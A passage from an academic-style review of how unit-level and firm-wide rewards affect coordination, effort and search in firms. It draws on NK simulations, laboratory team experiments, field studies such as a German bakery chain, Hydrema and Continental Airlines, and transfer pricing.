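It is harder to explain why short-sighted trading beats a well-drawn fixed division, but the constant reshuffling of decisions may be the cause. Short-sighted units went on trading about four decisions per round, while far-sighted units stopped after about seven rounds. Each trade alters which changes the units will accept, and this can free a firm that is stuck on a poor set of choices. The new holder of a decision still has a reason to keep a set of choices that is good for the firm when the weight is high, but may undo it when the weight is low. Reshuffling is a likelier cause than the one suggested by Leitner (2023) in *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation*, which compares the trading to job rotation and suggests that units end up with the tasks they perform best. In the model,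 a decision contributes the same amount whoever holds it, so no unit can be better at a task than another.

Trading also changes how much weight a unit gives the others' contributions. At α = .25, a unit that has collected five decisions counts them one and a half times as much as its own, while a unit left with one decision counts them about a fifth as much. Leitner's results are therefore averages over firms whose units have different weights.

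The 2023 model covers eight patterns of coupling and twenty values of α, from .05 to 1. At the start, a value of .2 is a firm-wide reward, and at .05 a unit counts the others' contributions almost five times as much as its own. Short-sighted trading under altruistic rewards again gave the best results, especially when many couplings crossed between units. Under individualistic rewards, firms did better with a fixed division or far-sighted trading. α made little difference when the decisions fell into separate or nearly separate blocks. Leitner does not identify a best value. The curves come from neural networks fitted to the simulated results and averaged over the other settings, which could smooth away a narrow peak.

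Far-sighted units rarely found the right boundaries. A unit sees only the contributions of its own decisions, so when another unit's change affects one of those contributions, the first unit may wrongly conclude that two of its own decisions are coupled. In one pattern, fewer than 10% of cases kept as many couplings inside units as the fixed division did. Altruistic rewards made the boundaries slightly better, although firms with these rewards also needed good boundaries less.

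### Rewards with different time horizons

In Blanco-Fernández's simulation of executive pay, department heads are always rewarded for their own units, while how far ahead the chief executive looks varies. When no couplings crossed departments, firms reached .970 of the possible maximum if the chief executive looked one period ahead, .909 for ten periods and .899 for a hundred. With five couplings per decision, placed at random, the figures were .914, .824 and .813.

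Blanco-Fernández attributes the losses to misaligned incentives, but the firm still loses six or seven points when no couplings cross departments and any change that helps a department also helps the firm. Forecasting is probably a large part of the cause, since a chief executive who looks further ahead has to guess what departments will propose later and makes more mistakes. Choosing new department heads every period raised the lowest figure from .899 to .992 in the uncoupled firm, but only from .813 to .824 in the coupled firm. New heads can bring new options but cannot prevent one department's choices from spoiling another's.

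### Choosing a weight

The models agree more on whether to raise or lower the weight than on how large it should be. More coupling between units favours a higher weight. Three things favour a lower one: unreliable figures, if the coupling is partial; units acting simultaneously without review; and, as in the economic models, effort that responds strongly to a unit's own results. The simulations assume the strength of each influence, so a firm would have to estimate these strengths itself before it could calculate a weight.

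The same pay formula can produce different weights in firms with different numbers of units. If a company ties half of each manager's bonus to the unit's result and half to the average result of all its units, w is one-third with two units, one-sixth with five, and about .09 with ten. A company that adds units without changing the formula moves its managers closer to own-unit rewards.

### Stronger rewards for new ideas

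The incentive weight determines the mix of a reward but not its size. In the basic NK model the size has no effect, because managers make any change that raises their reward, however slightly. In *Motivating Organizational Search*, Baumann and Stieglitz study employees whose effort does depend on the size of the reward. These employees look for new projects, and senior managers choose which to carry out. Resources are scarce, so the firm can take on only a few projects per period, and one employee's good idea lowers the chance that the firm will choose another's.

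Suppose a firm can carry out two projects and pays 10 for each one it chooses. If employees produce four equally good ideas, each idea is worth 5 on average to the person who had it. If the firm doubles the payment to 20 and employees respond with eight ideas, each is still worth 5, but the firm now pays 40 instead of 20 for two projects.

In the simulation, weak rewards produced enough modest improvements but too few radical ones. Strong rewards did not reliably produce more radical ideas. They created an expensive surplus of good projects, and the backlog discouraged employees from searching further. Baumann and Stieglitz found this even though their model leaves out other known drawbacks of strong rewards, such as sabotage and the neglect of work that is hard to measure. Stronger rewards can still be worthwhile in small firms, or when an idea takes persistent work to develop.

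A firm-wide reward should reduce the rivalry, since everyone would gain from the best project no matter who proposed it. It would also bring back free riding, and the model does not compare the two problems.

### Comparison with sister units

More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies judge a unit by how it performs relative to other units, according to a survey cited by Baumann, Eggers and Stieglitz in *Regulating Organizational Search*. A bonus equal to a unit's lead over its sister unit would put a weight of −1 on the sister unit's performance, so each unit would gain from the other's losses. In Case 2, both units would then make the switch that takes the firm from .70 to .40.

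In the model by Baumann and colleagues, units always work as hard as they can, and comparing their performance with a target determines what kind of search they do. A unit that meets its target refines its current technology, while a unit that misses its target looks for a new one. The target can be the unit's own past performance or the performance of its sister units.

Suppose two divisions earned 8 and 6 last year and, in a weaker market, earn 7 and 5 this year. If each division is judged against its own past, both have failed, so both look for something new and nobody refines the better technology. Judging them against each other instead leads the first to continue with what it has while the second explores, so the firm always does both kinds of search. The comparison also keeps the leading division from giving up a good technology after one unlucky result, as long as it stays ahead.

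In the simulation, these effects improved performance when the firm's surroundings changed slowly, but when the surroundings changed quickly, the leading unit could remain satisfied while its own results declined. The advantage of comparison also shrank or reversed if the firm had very few units, if resources were plentiful or if the units faced different conditions. Comparison helped most when the units' work was complementary, because it led them to coordinate the timing of their searches, and helped less when they competed for the same customers.

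Baumann and colleagues limit their argument to self-contained units with their own processes and profits, such as regional divisions or the branches of a chain. It does not apply to functional departments such as marketing and finance, which have no comparable results.

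## Experiments with people: laboratory teams and bonus trials

Most experiments on group and individual rewards use small teams and measure effort, whereas the simulations model departments that must find good combinations of choices. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about free riding and help between colleagues, but little about which reward leaves a firm stuck with a poor combination of choices.

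### Group pay and effort

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested several kinds of group pay on 408 students at New York University, most of whom worked in anonymous groups of six. In each round, every student chose a number between 0 and 100 to represent effort, at a cost of that number squared divided by 100. The group's output was the sum of the six numbers plus a random amount between −40 and 40, and each unit of output earned the group 1.5 points. Students saw their group's output but not one another's choices. Because the six efforts were added together, the students' decisions were not coupled, and a reward could change only how hard they worked.

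If the group shares its earnings equally, each member keeps a sixth of what extra effort brings in. Theory predicts that a self-interested student will then choose an effort of 12.5, although all six would do best at 75. The students moved toward free riding over many rounds but never quite reached the predicted level. The 33 groups that began with equal sharing averaged 34.9 in the first round and 18.6 in the 25th. If everyone chose that final average, each would earn about 24 points a round, compared with 56 at the best level and 17 at the predicted one.

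These groups then played 25 more rounds under a different scheme. One scheme was close to Holmstrom's remedy for free riding. Members shared the earnings if output reached 450, the average output when everyone chooses 75, and otherwise received about 1 point each. In another, two groups competed and the one with the lower output gave 360 points to the other, so winning was worth 120 points more to each member than losing. A third, called gainsharing, required a group to match its own past output before it could share anything.

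The table shows how mean effort under the target and the competition differed from mean effort under gainsharing, with 95% confidence intervals. The figures for the last five rounds also adjust for how hard each group worked when the new scheme began.

| Scheme | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between groups | +14.5 (6.5 to 22.5) | +7.8 (−7.3 to 22.9) |
| Target of 450 | +9.3 (1.6 to 17.0) | −16.7 (−27.8 to −5.6) |

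The target raised effort at first but then failed, probably because it was so risky. Even if all six members chose 75, bad luck would leave the group short about half the time, and each member would lose about 55 points. On average a member would earn roughly 3 points a round, hardly more than the 1 point for doing nothing. Groups gave up after missing the target enough times. Nalbantian and Schotter also tried a target of 240 and a version without the random amount, but competition still worked better. Members still faced the risk that a colleague would fall short, as one would expect from the second equilibrium in Holmstrom's scheme, where nobody works.

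Competition produced the highest average output, but it was still below 300, against a best of 450. Results also varied less from group to group than under the target or gainsharing. Neither group could affect the other's output, so the only way to win was to work harder. Nalbantian and Schotter warn that competition can weaken cooperation and reduce output when groups depend on one another, as units with coupled decisions usually do.

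In a separate experiment with 30 students, Nalbantian and Schotter replaced group pay with individual checks. A student caught choosing an effort level below 75 lost most of the round's pay. The median student chose 75 when the chance of a check was 70%, but almost no effort when it fell to 30%. Individual rewards therefore avoid free riding only if the firm can measure individual work reliably enough, and frequent checks are expensive.

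The students couldn't talk to each other, which probably made free riding worse. Nalbantian and Schotter cite earlier experiments in which communication greatly changed how people behaved. Wageman and Baker (1997) also found that free riding was weak in small groups that worked face to face. A department whose members see each other every day is probably closer to those groups than to six strangers at computer terminals.

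### Speed and accuracy

Rewards can affect more than effort when people need each other's knowledge. In *Cooperation, competition, and team performance*, Beersma, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2003) assigned 75 four-person teams to a cooperative or a competitive reward. Teams under the competitive reward were faster but less accurate. An earlier version, *Which Reward Structure Works Best?* (2002), describes the task as a simulated command-and-control exercise and reports that the reward had a stronger effect on weaker team members. Teams of extroverted and agreeable people did better under the cooperative reward, while teams low on both traits did better under the competitive one.

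In *Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2011) attribute the difference between speed and accuracy to how much each depends on teammates. One person can work faster alone, so speed responds to individual effort. Accuracy may require information that a teammate holds, and people with competing interests have less reason to share it. The reward therefore increased effort but weakened coordination.

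Whether competitive or cooperative rewards are better depends on how much an error costs relative to what a correct case earns. Suppose a competitive team handles 100 cases and gets 10 wrong, while a cooperative team handles 80 and gets 4 wrong. The competitive team has 14 more correct cases but also 6 more errors, so its work is worth more only if an error costs less than about 2.3 times what a correct case earns. An experimenter who combines correct cases and errors into a single score has to assume a value for that ratio.

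The experiment may also overstate how much accuracy a team would lose under own-unit rewards, where the firm pays each member for their own results. In the theory behind the experiment, a reward is competitive when one member's gain is another's loss. That corresponds to an incentive weight below 0, as in the bonus for beating a sister unit, whereas a member with an own-unit reward is indifferent to colleagues' results.

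### When the reward changes

Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Cutthroat cooperation*, changed the reward between two rounds of a team task. They argue that teams find it harder to move from competitive to cooperative rewards than the other way round. According to Barnes and colleagues, teams that moved to cooperative rewards still focused on their individual work, cooperated little and behaved much like teams that had competitive rewards throughout.

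This complicates Rivkin and Siggelkow's advice that a firm facing a major change should let units pursue their own interests first and integrate them later. Their simulated departments have no habits, so they follow the new structure immediately. Real managers who have spent years guarding information may keep guarding it after their bonuses change. The firm may then have to wait longer for the benefits of integration, or change more than pay. However, Johnson and colleagues started with competitive rewards, which probably leave more distrust than rewards based only on a unit's own results.

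Nalbantian and Schotter also found that earlier rewards affected later effort, but in their experiment the harmful reward was group pay. Groups that had already spent 25 rounds under equal sharing worked less hard under almost every later scheme than groups that began with that scheme. Groups that had worked hard under another scheme still free rode when they moved to equal sharing. Nalbantian and Schotter attribute the lower effort after equal sharing to a lack of trust among people who have watched each other shirk. In both experiments, people seem to have carried over bad experience with colleagues, whichever reward had produced it.

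### Why mixed rewards disappoint

Many researchers have recommended paying partly for individual and partly for group results, hoping to get both speed and accuracy. Barnes and colleagues compared this mixture with pure group pay. Teams under the mixture worked faster but less accurately, and members focused on their own tasks and helped colleagues less with theirs. They also describe an experiment by Quigley and colleagues (2007) in which 60 pairs of students made decisions in a simulation. Pairs under the mixture shared less information than pairs under group pay, and not significantly more than pairs under individual pay.

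Barnes and colleagues explain this as a social dilemma, like the prisoner's dilemma in Case 2. Some people act from greed, and others fear that colleagues will take advantage of them if they cooperate.

The pay formula may explain it, even without greed or fear. Suppose each member's bonus in a four-person team depends half on their own result and half on the team's average. Their own result then has a weight of .625 in their bonus and each colleague's has .125, so the incentive weight is only .2. Suppose also that ten minutes of a member's time adds either 1 to their own result or 2 to a colleague's. The table shows what the member gains from each use of the time.

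| Reward | Own work | Helping |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | 0 |
| Half individual, half group | .625 | .25 |
| Group | .25 | .5 |

The member helps only under group pay. Under the mixture, the member would help only if helping were more than five times as productive as working alone. But the mixture pays the member two and a half times as much for their own work as group pay does, which would explain why mixed teams work faster. To make this member help, the firm would have to tie less than a fifth of the bonus to individual results. An experiment that tests one mixture therefore gives little evidence about other mixtures.

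Ruth Wageman's study of Xerox technicians (1995) is harder to explain. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, 152 groups of maintenance workers with a history of individual pay either stayed on it or moved to group pay or a mixture of the two. Groups under the mixture had weaker norms of effort and cooperation and performed worse.

The formula can explain why a mixture might do worse than individual pay. Moving a four-person group to the half-and-half bonus cuts the return on a member's own work from 1 to .625 but still leaves most help unprofitable, so the firm loses effort and gains little cooperation. The formula can't explain why a mixture would do worse than group pay, which gives people even less reason to work hard. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the groups' history of individual pay affected the results. But the groups that moved to pure group pay had the same history, so it can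 explain the difference only if the individual part of the mixture preserved old habits. In later work, Wageman suggested that people under mixed rewards spend much of their time on their own pursuits and avoid tasks that depend on others.

The result may also depend on how the technicians' work was organized. Technicians do much maintenance alone, though a colleague's advice can help, so their work was probably moderately coupled. Wageman and Baker later found that how much people cooperated depended on how much their tasks required it, not on whether they shared rewards, although shared rewards did affect performance. A company that wants its technicians to cooperate may therefore have to give them shared tasks as well as shared rewards.

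A mixture can do harm in other ways if its individual part is competitive. Dutcher and colleagues (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, studied teams whose members differed in ability and could help one another. Competitive bonuses made members work harder for themselves but help each other less, and the team lost more from the missing help than it gained from the extra effort.

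Pearsall, Christian and Ellis (2010), in *Motivating Interdependent Teams*, hypothesized that a hybrid reward would do better than either a shared or an individual one. Economic theory also predicts this when free riding and harm to colleagues are both serious, provided the firm chooses the weights on the two rewards well.

### Team bonuses in working firms

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) tested a team bonus in a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees, or about seven per shop. The researchers selected half of the shops at random, and the chain offered these shops a bonus for passing sales targets. Sales in these shops rose by 3%, and each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit. Wages rose by 2.2%. When the chain later extended the bonus to the other shops, their performance caught up, which makes it less likely that the original gain was due to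 chance.

The number of customers served also rose by 3%, so average sales per customer hardly changed. This suggests that the bonus mainly led employees to work harder and faster.

Each employee received only a small part of what their extra effort earned for the shop, but free riding did not cancel the gain. Friebel and colleagues attribute this mainly to complementary efforts, meaning that each person's work makes the others' more valuable. For example, someone who serves quickly sells more if a colleague keeps the shelves full. This kind of coupling strengthens a group reward. The researchers also find that peer pressure did little to overcome free riding. At least in shops of this size, that gives only limited support to Arya, Fellingham and Glover's idea that group pay makes colleagues police one another.

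*Team incentives and performance*, the working-paper version, calls a team bonus the natural choice because the bakery did not measure individual performance and employees moved between tasks as needed. The trial compares a team bonus with no bonus, not with individual pay. It also avoids most of the conflict between units, since one shop's choices probably have little effect on another's sales. Within a shop, the bonus works like a firm-wide reward, but within the chain it is an own-unit reward. The result supports rewarding a small unit whose members depend on each other and whose decisions hardly affect other units.

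In *Team incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2013) studied workers who could choose their teammates. Ranking the teams reduced average productivity by 14%, while introducing a tournament raised it by 24%. Both made workers more likely to choose teammates of similar ability and less likely to choose friends. Rewards can therefore affect productivity partly by changing who works with whom, even if nobody changes how hard they work in a given team.

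That change can help or hurt a firm. Grouping able workers together may produce some excellent teams but leave weaker workers with nobody to learn from, and friends may coordinate more easily than strangers. The simulations omit this effect because a department in an NK model has no members who might leave. Bandiera and colleagues did not compare team pay with individual pay either. Their tournament result agrees with Nalbantian and Schotter's, but rankings lowered productivity, so comparing teams does not reliably raise it.

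### Reviews of many studies

A review can average out the peculiarities of a single workplace or laboratory task. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, combined 146 studies of individual and team incentives with 31,861 participants. They draw practical lessons from differences in the size and frequency of rewards, team composition and how members divided the money. *How financial incentives affect performance*, a VoxEU article on a meta-analysis of economic experiments, lists the choice between individual and group rewards among the factors that explain why results differ.

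*Comparisons of the effects of individual and collective performance-related pay on performance* (Wood, Leoni and Ladley, 2023) covers only studies that compare the two kinds of pay directly. This is a fairer test than comparing separate studies of team and individual bonuses, which often involve different kinds of work. According to the University of Leicester's summary, collective pay did better in 61% of the studies and individual pay in none.

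These figures are evidence against the view that free riding usually makes group pay worse than individual pay. However, a count of studies gives a small advantage as much weight as a large one. Firms and researchers also tend to try team pay where people already work together, so the review may include few jobs in which individual pay would have its greatest advantage. The review also counts both team bonuses and profit sharing as collective pay, which is the most important limitation for a firm choosing between unit-level and firm-wide bonuses.

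### Bonuses for problems that require search

Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks*, come closest to testing the search for good combinations. Their experiment involved more than 3,000 customers of a company that operates escape rooms, where teams solve a series of puzzles within a time limit. The researchers chose this setting because teams face unfamiliar, complex problems and have to collect and recombine information. The coupling is strong because a team can't use half of a code until somebody finds the other half.

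LMU Munich's *Incentives boost team performance* reports that a bonus for finishing within 45 minutes more than doubled the share of escape-room teams that did so. The improvement came from the money, not from having a 45-minute target. It made little difference whether the researchers described the bonus as something to win or something to lose. People who pay to visit an escape room already want to get out, but the bonus also worked in a second group of participants who were probably less motivated.

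The bonus seems to have improved coordination as well as effort. The study appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024, and Ulm University's account of it emphasizes leadership and good team organization. If a bonus leads a team to put someone in charge, it may produce some of the coordination that a reviewing head supplies in the simulations. Simulated managers cannot appoint a head, because the researcher decides in advance whether there is one.

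In a related experiment with more than 1,700 participants, Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues, in *The Efficacy of Tournaments for Nonroutine Team Tasks*, separated the social effects of a tournament from those of its prize money. Making people more aware of their team's identity did not improve performance, and concern for how the team would look to others motivated mainly the best teams. Publishing a league table of a company's units may therefore do little to improve the weak ones.

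*Meeting the challenge of workplace change* examined how 62 three-person teams of Chinese university students, assigned to cooperative or competitive rewards in a card game, adapted when their situation changed. Cooperative teams adapted better because members updated their shared understanding of the task, while competition prevented this. The reward thus changed coordination, not just effort. But the benefit of a shared understanding disappeared when the environment was uncertain, so it is doubtful whether the advantage would extend to a firm whose market keeps changing.

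Even the escape room differs from a simulated firm in important ways. Everyone in the team shares the same reward, so nobody has a departmental result to protect. The members can talk, and when a lock opens, they know they have found the right combination, whereas simulated managers receive no such signal.

A closer test would give participants in two departments several coupled decisions each, without telling them what the combinations are worth. The researchers would pay some participants for their department's results and others for the firm's, and give only half of the firms a head who reviews proposals. Rivkin and Siggelkow's model predicts that own-unit rewards do better without a head and firm-wide rewards do better with one. Letting participants talk in some firms would also test whether firm-wide rewards still do worse than own-unit rewards without a head when participants can agree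 on who moves first.

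## Company records: group pay, unit managers' bonuses and what followed

In the company records below, output rose after firms chose to introduce group pay, even where each person's share of the gain was tiny. These firms had previously used individual pay or fixed wages, so their records are better evidence about free riding than about the choice between unit-level and firm-wide rewards.

### From individual to team piece rates

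Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved from individual to group piece rates over three years. Workers who had earned a fixed sum for each item they finished were instead paid according to what their team finished. Productivity rose by 14% on average, although free riding alone would have lowered it.

The most productive workers tended to join teams first, although many of them earned less as a result, so they must have valued something about teamwork besides the pay. Because they joined first, a simple comparison of output under the two schemes is misleading. Suppose a worker who makes 120 pieces a day alone makes 126 after joining a team, while a worker who makes 80 stays on the individual rate. Their output differs by 46 pieces, but joining the team added only 6.

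The gains were largest in the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined. Hamilton and colleagues take this as a sign that teams draw on collaborative skills that are less useful to people working alone. Among teams of the same average ability, those with a wider mix of abilities produced more, perhaps because weaker members learned from stronger ones. Members of the early teams were also the keenest to join, so a plant that put everyone into teams at once might gain less than 14%.

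### A bonus for the department and the plant

*Does Group-Based Incentive Pay Lead To Higher Productivity?* (Frederiksen, Hansen and Manchester, 2022) had a clearer comparison group. The Danish company Hydrema builds dump trucks and excavators in two nearly identical factories, one in Denmark and the other 800 kilometres away in Germany. Both paid fixed wages until mid-2015, when the Danish factory added a group bonus. The work is strongly coupled because each machine contains more than 2,000 components and one worker's output is the next worker's input.

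The company multiplies three figures to measure each worker's performance: attendance, the share of time spent on productive orders, and speed relative to a standard time for the task. In the 18 months before the bonus, the two factories averaged 65.1 and 64.6 on this measure. Afterwards, the Danish factory averaged 83.3 and the German one 69.5. The size of the bonus's apparent effect depends heavily on which figures are compared.

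| Comparison | Rise in performance |
|---|---|
| Danish factory, average since 2009 against average under the bonus | 50% |
| Danish factory's change against the German factory's | 19% |
| The same, following individual workers | 14% |

The first figure includes improvements that the Danish factory made before the bonus existed, and others that the German factory made without a bonus. The gap between the second and third comes from changes in the workforce. After mid-2015, newcomers were better than the people who left, and the share of workers leaving each quarter fell from 6.6% to 3.6%. About two-thirds of the 14% gain among existing workers came from faster work and one-third from fewer absences.

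The bonus gave each worker in the Danish factory only a very weak financial incentive. It gave equal weight to improvements in the worker's department, typically 30 people, and in the whole plant. By the company's formula, someone who alone raised their speed by 20 percentage points would earn about a tenth of a krone more per hour, on a wage of around 170 kroner. In the records, which cover about 93 workers at a time, performance still rose among nearly all workers, with exceptions only at the extremes.

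Frederiksen and colleagues attribute this to trust, a common goal and a shared identity. A committee of managers, workers, unions and the employers' organization had designed the scheme, and the company had promised that nobody's pay would fall. The 19% is therefore the combined effect of the bonus and the way it was introduced, and a company that only announced the same formula might gain less.

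Group pay does not always affect everyone so evenly. Frederiksen and colleagues point out that some workers' output in the garment plant fell seriously, and that median productivity in some teams dropped below their least productive member's initial level. They also describe a study by Hansen (1997) in which the least productive employees did better under a group bonus, while the most productive did no better or did worse.

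The Danish bonus combines a unit-level and a plant-wide reward. With four departments of equal size, it would have an incentive weight of .2, like the half-and-half bonus in a four-person team. The finance chief wanted both levels in the formula so that departments would collaborate. But the factory never tried either level alone, so its results can't show whether .2 was a good choice.

### Steel mills and problem-solving teams

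Hydrema's workers mostly did the same tasks faster. *Opportunity Counts* (Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2007) studied mills that reheat steel and roll it into bars. Workers there had less room to speed up, since the mills already run day and night. The paper measured productivity by yield, the tons of steel that meet the quality standard divided by the tons loaded onto the line. Workers can raise yield by finding out why bars jam, or by tracing a fault before it spoils a large batch.

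The data cover 34 production lines at 19 companies, with about five years of monthly figures for each line. The main comparison is of each line's results before and after it changed its practices. Group pay raised productivity on all kinds of lines. Problem-solving teams, in which workers meet to find the causes of faults, raised it further on lines with complex processes. In a working-paper version of the article, also called *Opportunity Counts*, Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw (2001) estimated that teams and group pay together added over 3,000 tons a year on average, worth more than $1.4 million. Frederiksen and colleagues cite a gain of up to 20% of the yield a line had been losing, so a line that turned 90% of its steel into good bars could reach 92%.

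Of the company studies here, this one is closest to the search problem in the simulations. A fault on a complex line can depend on several people's settings at once, and one worker alone may be unable to find the combination that fixes it. Group pay gives them all a reason to want it fixed, but the meeting lets them look for the combination together. Similarly, a firm-wide reward in the simulations could not help two units make a joint change that neither could propose.

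However, the mills adopted teams only on lines that already had group pay, so there is no evidence of how teams would perform without it. The two practices may depend on each other, or teams may work just as well under fixed wages. Each group pay plan also covered a single production line, so it was closer to an own-unit reward than a firm-wide one, and the results do not show whether one line's gains harmed another line.

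### A bonus shared by 35,000 people

In February 1995 Continental Airlines promised its 35,000 hourly employees a monthly bonus if the whole company met a punctuality goal. Knez and Simester (2001) conclude in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* that the scheme raised employees' performance despite the danger of free riding.

An invented example shows how large that danger was. Suppose the bonus is $100, the airline flies 60,000 flights a month, and the share that arrives on time typically varies by five percentage points around the goal. One more on-time flight then has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of lifting the company over the goal that month. A worker who keeps a flight on time gains 1.3 cents on average, although the staff as a whole gains about $470.

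Knez and Simester suggest that the scheme worked because Continental's employees belonged to autonomous work groups, whose members could monitor one another. In a group of ten at a gate, everyone can see who is holding up the flight. But with the numbers above, the ten of them together gain only 13 cents when a colleague speeds up, so they have little financial reason to confront anyone. Monitoring can explain the result only if speaking to a colleague is almost no trouble, or if employees also care about letting the group down. Peer pressure did little to overcome free riding in the German bakery chain trial, which is a reason for caution about this explanation.

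The comparison group was airports where workers were not eligible for the bonus, according to the working-paper version, *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (2000). Company-wide improvements therefore do not count as effects of the bonus. But the airports are coupled, since an aircraft that leaves one on time is more likely to leave the next on time. A bonus at one airport can thus improve the record of a comparison airport. If this happened often, the comparison understates the bonus's effect.

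A firm-wide measure can also be a poor measure of the firm's performance. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* describes five airlines that tied company-wide bonuses to their rank in the US government's monthly punctuality tables, which count a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule. A crew with one flight running 16 minutes late and another 40 minutes late has a reason to hurry the first. Cutting the second delay to 20 minutes would help passengers far more but leave the ranking unchanged.

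Measured results can also rise because managers move resources. Frederiksen and colleagues describe a public-sector scheme, studied by Burgess and colleagues (2010), in which performance improved mainly because managers assigned more time and better workers to the tasks that earned the bonus, taking those workers from tasks that earned none. In a firm with coupled units, such a move could lower another unit's results.

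### How firms pay the heads of units

Division heads make many more decisions that bind other units than baggage handlers or machinists do, so the choice between own-unit and firm-wide rewards matters more for their bonuses. Two accounting studies examined what firms base these bonuses on. Bushman, Indjejikian and Smith (1995) used sales between a firm's segments as one measure of how much its units depended on one another, while Keating (1997) surveyed division managers and considered how much each division affected the others. Both found that when units depended more on one another, firms relied more on results above the unit level.

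Economic theory predicts that pattern, because an own-unit reward does more harm when one manager's choices affect other divisions' profits. But sales between segments could produce the same pattern for a different reason. The more divisions trade, the more their profits depend on transfer prices, and the less reliably those profits measure what each manager achieved. A firm might then use company-wide results because it distrusts the divisional figures, even if no manager's choices harm other divisions. Keating's approach is less open to this objection, since it measures a division's effect on others rather than trade between them.

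Both studies are about why firms choose the rewards they do. They do not compare the later performance of firms that chose differently, so they are more direct evidence for the theory's account of how firms behave than for its claim about which reward works better.

### Weaker pay and more exploration

Few company studies record whether employees search for new options. *How Performance Incentives Shape Individual Exploration and Exploitation* uses records of commercial projects run by sales staff at a South Korean e-commerce firm. When the firm weakened the link between pay and performance, staff spent more of their effort on new ideas relative to existing ones. The increase came mainly from high performers. New projects also turned out better as staff gained experience with them, especially for those whose work was complex.

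The result is puzzling if sales staff care only about money. Halving a commission halves the income someone gives up by trying a new kind of project, but it also halves what they would earn if the project succeeded, so the choice should stay the same, as it does in the basic NK model. Lower commissions would change the choice for staff who dislike risk, because they would lose less money if the project failed, and for staff who enjoy new work for its own sake. High performers risk the most income by leaving their existing projects, which may be why the change affected them most.

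Strong rewards also produced little radical innovation in Baumann and Stieglitz's simulated firm, but for a different reason, which was that employees crowded one another out. Both results may be relevant to the incentive weight, although neither is about it. A firm that replaces individual commissions with a company-wide bonus also weakens the link between each person's results and their pay. If its staff then explore more, the weaker link may be the cause, and a fixed salary might have had the same effect.

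### Pay schemes that firms choose for themselves

Firms choose pay schemes they expect to suit them, so a difference in performance between firms with different schemes need not be caused by the schemes. The invented example below shows the output of two plants under each kind of pay.

| Plant | Individual pay | Group pay |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled work | 80 | 90 |
| Separate work | 100 | 95 |

Each plant chooses the scheme that works better for it. Group pay raises output by 10 in the first plant and would lower it by 5 in the second, so only the first adopts it. A researcher who compares the plants finds an output of 90 under group pay and 100 under individual pay, and may conclude that group pay lowers output by 10. With other numbers, the comparison could overstate the benefit of group pay.

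Following one plant through a change of pay scheme gives a better estimate for that plant, but the estimate may not apply elsewhere. Hydrema never seriously considered individual pay because its production needed flexibility and collaboration. Replacing windshields, by contrast, is a job one person can do alone. Frederiksen and colleagues report that Lazear (2000) found a 44% rise in productivity at a windshield replacement company after it moved from fixed to individual performance pay, with half of the rise due to better workers joining or staying. The results from the two companies are compatible, but neither is a guide for a firm with moderately coupled work.

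The timing of a change can also make its effect hard to judge. Kathryn Shaw, one of the researchers on the steel study, says in Stanford GSB's *Encouraging Teamwork Can Boost Manufacturing Productivity* (2008) that some mills adopt teams only after their results have been at their worst or a new owner has bought them. A mill at its lowest point would probably recover somewhat anyway, and new owners usually change more than the teams. Boning and colleagues report that correcting for such selection hardly altered their estimates, though any such correction depends on assumptions about why mills adopt teams. At Hydrema, performance in the two factories followed similar trends before the bonus, which makes it less likely that a recovery was already under way in Denmark. But with only one factory on each side, any other change in Denmark after mid-2015 would look like an effect of the bonus.

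The pattern in division heads' bonuses may not be strong evidence for firm-wide rewards where units are coupled, because firms may choose their rewards badly. Henderson and Kaplan (2005), in *Inertia and Incentives*, give reasons why they might. Much of what a firm rewards depends on an unwritten understanding, which employees trust because managers have honoured it for years. A new scheme can seem to break that understanding, and in an unfamiliar business neither managers nor employees know yet which behaviour deserves a reward.

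Their example is Andersen Consulting, which began hiring experienced strategy consultants in the late 1980s. The newcomers expected large individual bonuses, but the existing staff trusted a system that paid consultants no bonuses at all. Andersen tried several pay arrangements close to its old system, and many of the newcomers left. Its records are therefore poor evidence that strategy consulting works best without individual bonuses, since the firm stayed close to its old system out of habit rather than because it had judged that system best for the work.

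Companies were also slow to make the changes that succeeded. Hydrema tracked individual performance for years before it paid anyone for improving it, and its profits rose after it began doing so. Only 12% of the steel lines had problem-solving teams when the study began, and the researchers doubted that the cost of running teams was high enough to explain why so few lines had them.

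## Profit centres and transfer prices in practice

A firm can keep own-unit rewards and make units pay for what they take from one another, instead of mixing unit and company results in a bonus formula. Each unit then becomes a *profit centre*, with its own revenues and costs and a manager who answers for the difference. When one profit centre supplies another, the transfer price is revenue for the seller and a cost for the buyer. It cancels out in the firm's total profit but can change both units' decisions. Baldenius (2009) points out in *Internal Pricing* that only one division books the revenue when the firm sells a final product. Without a transfer price, the divisions that supplied the parts would have little reason to supply them, or to supply good ones.

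### Hirshleifer's rule

*On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (Hirshleifer, 1956) argues for a transfer price equal to the supplying division's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The buying division then faces the same cost as the firm, so the quantity that is best for the division is also best for the firm.

Suppose one division makes a component for 20 per unit. Another spends 10 per unit on finishing it and can sell q units at a price of 100 − q each. Selling one more unit adds 100 − 2q to revenue, because the price falls on all the others. The firm should expand until this added revenue equals the full unit cost of 30. It then sells 35 units at 65 each and makes a profit of 1,225.

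If the supplying division can set its own price t, the buying division orders (90 − t)/2 units, and the supplier earns most by charging 55. Sales fall to 17.5 units at 82.50 each. The supplier earns 612.50 and the buyer 306.25, for a total of 918.75, a quarter less than the firm could have earned. Economists call this double marginalization, because each division adds its own margin.

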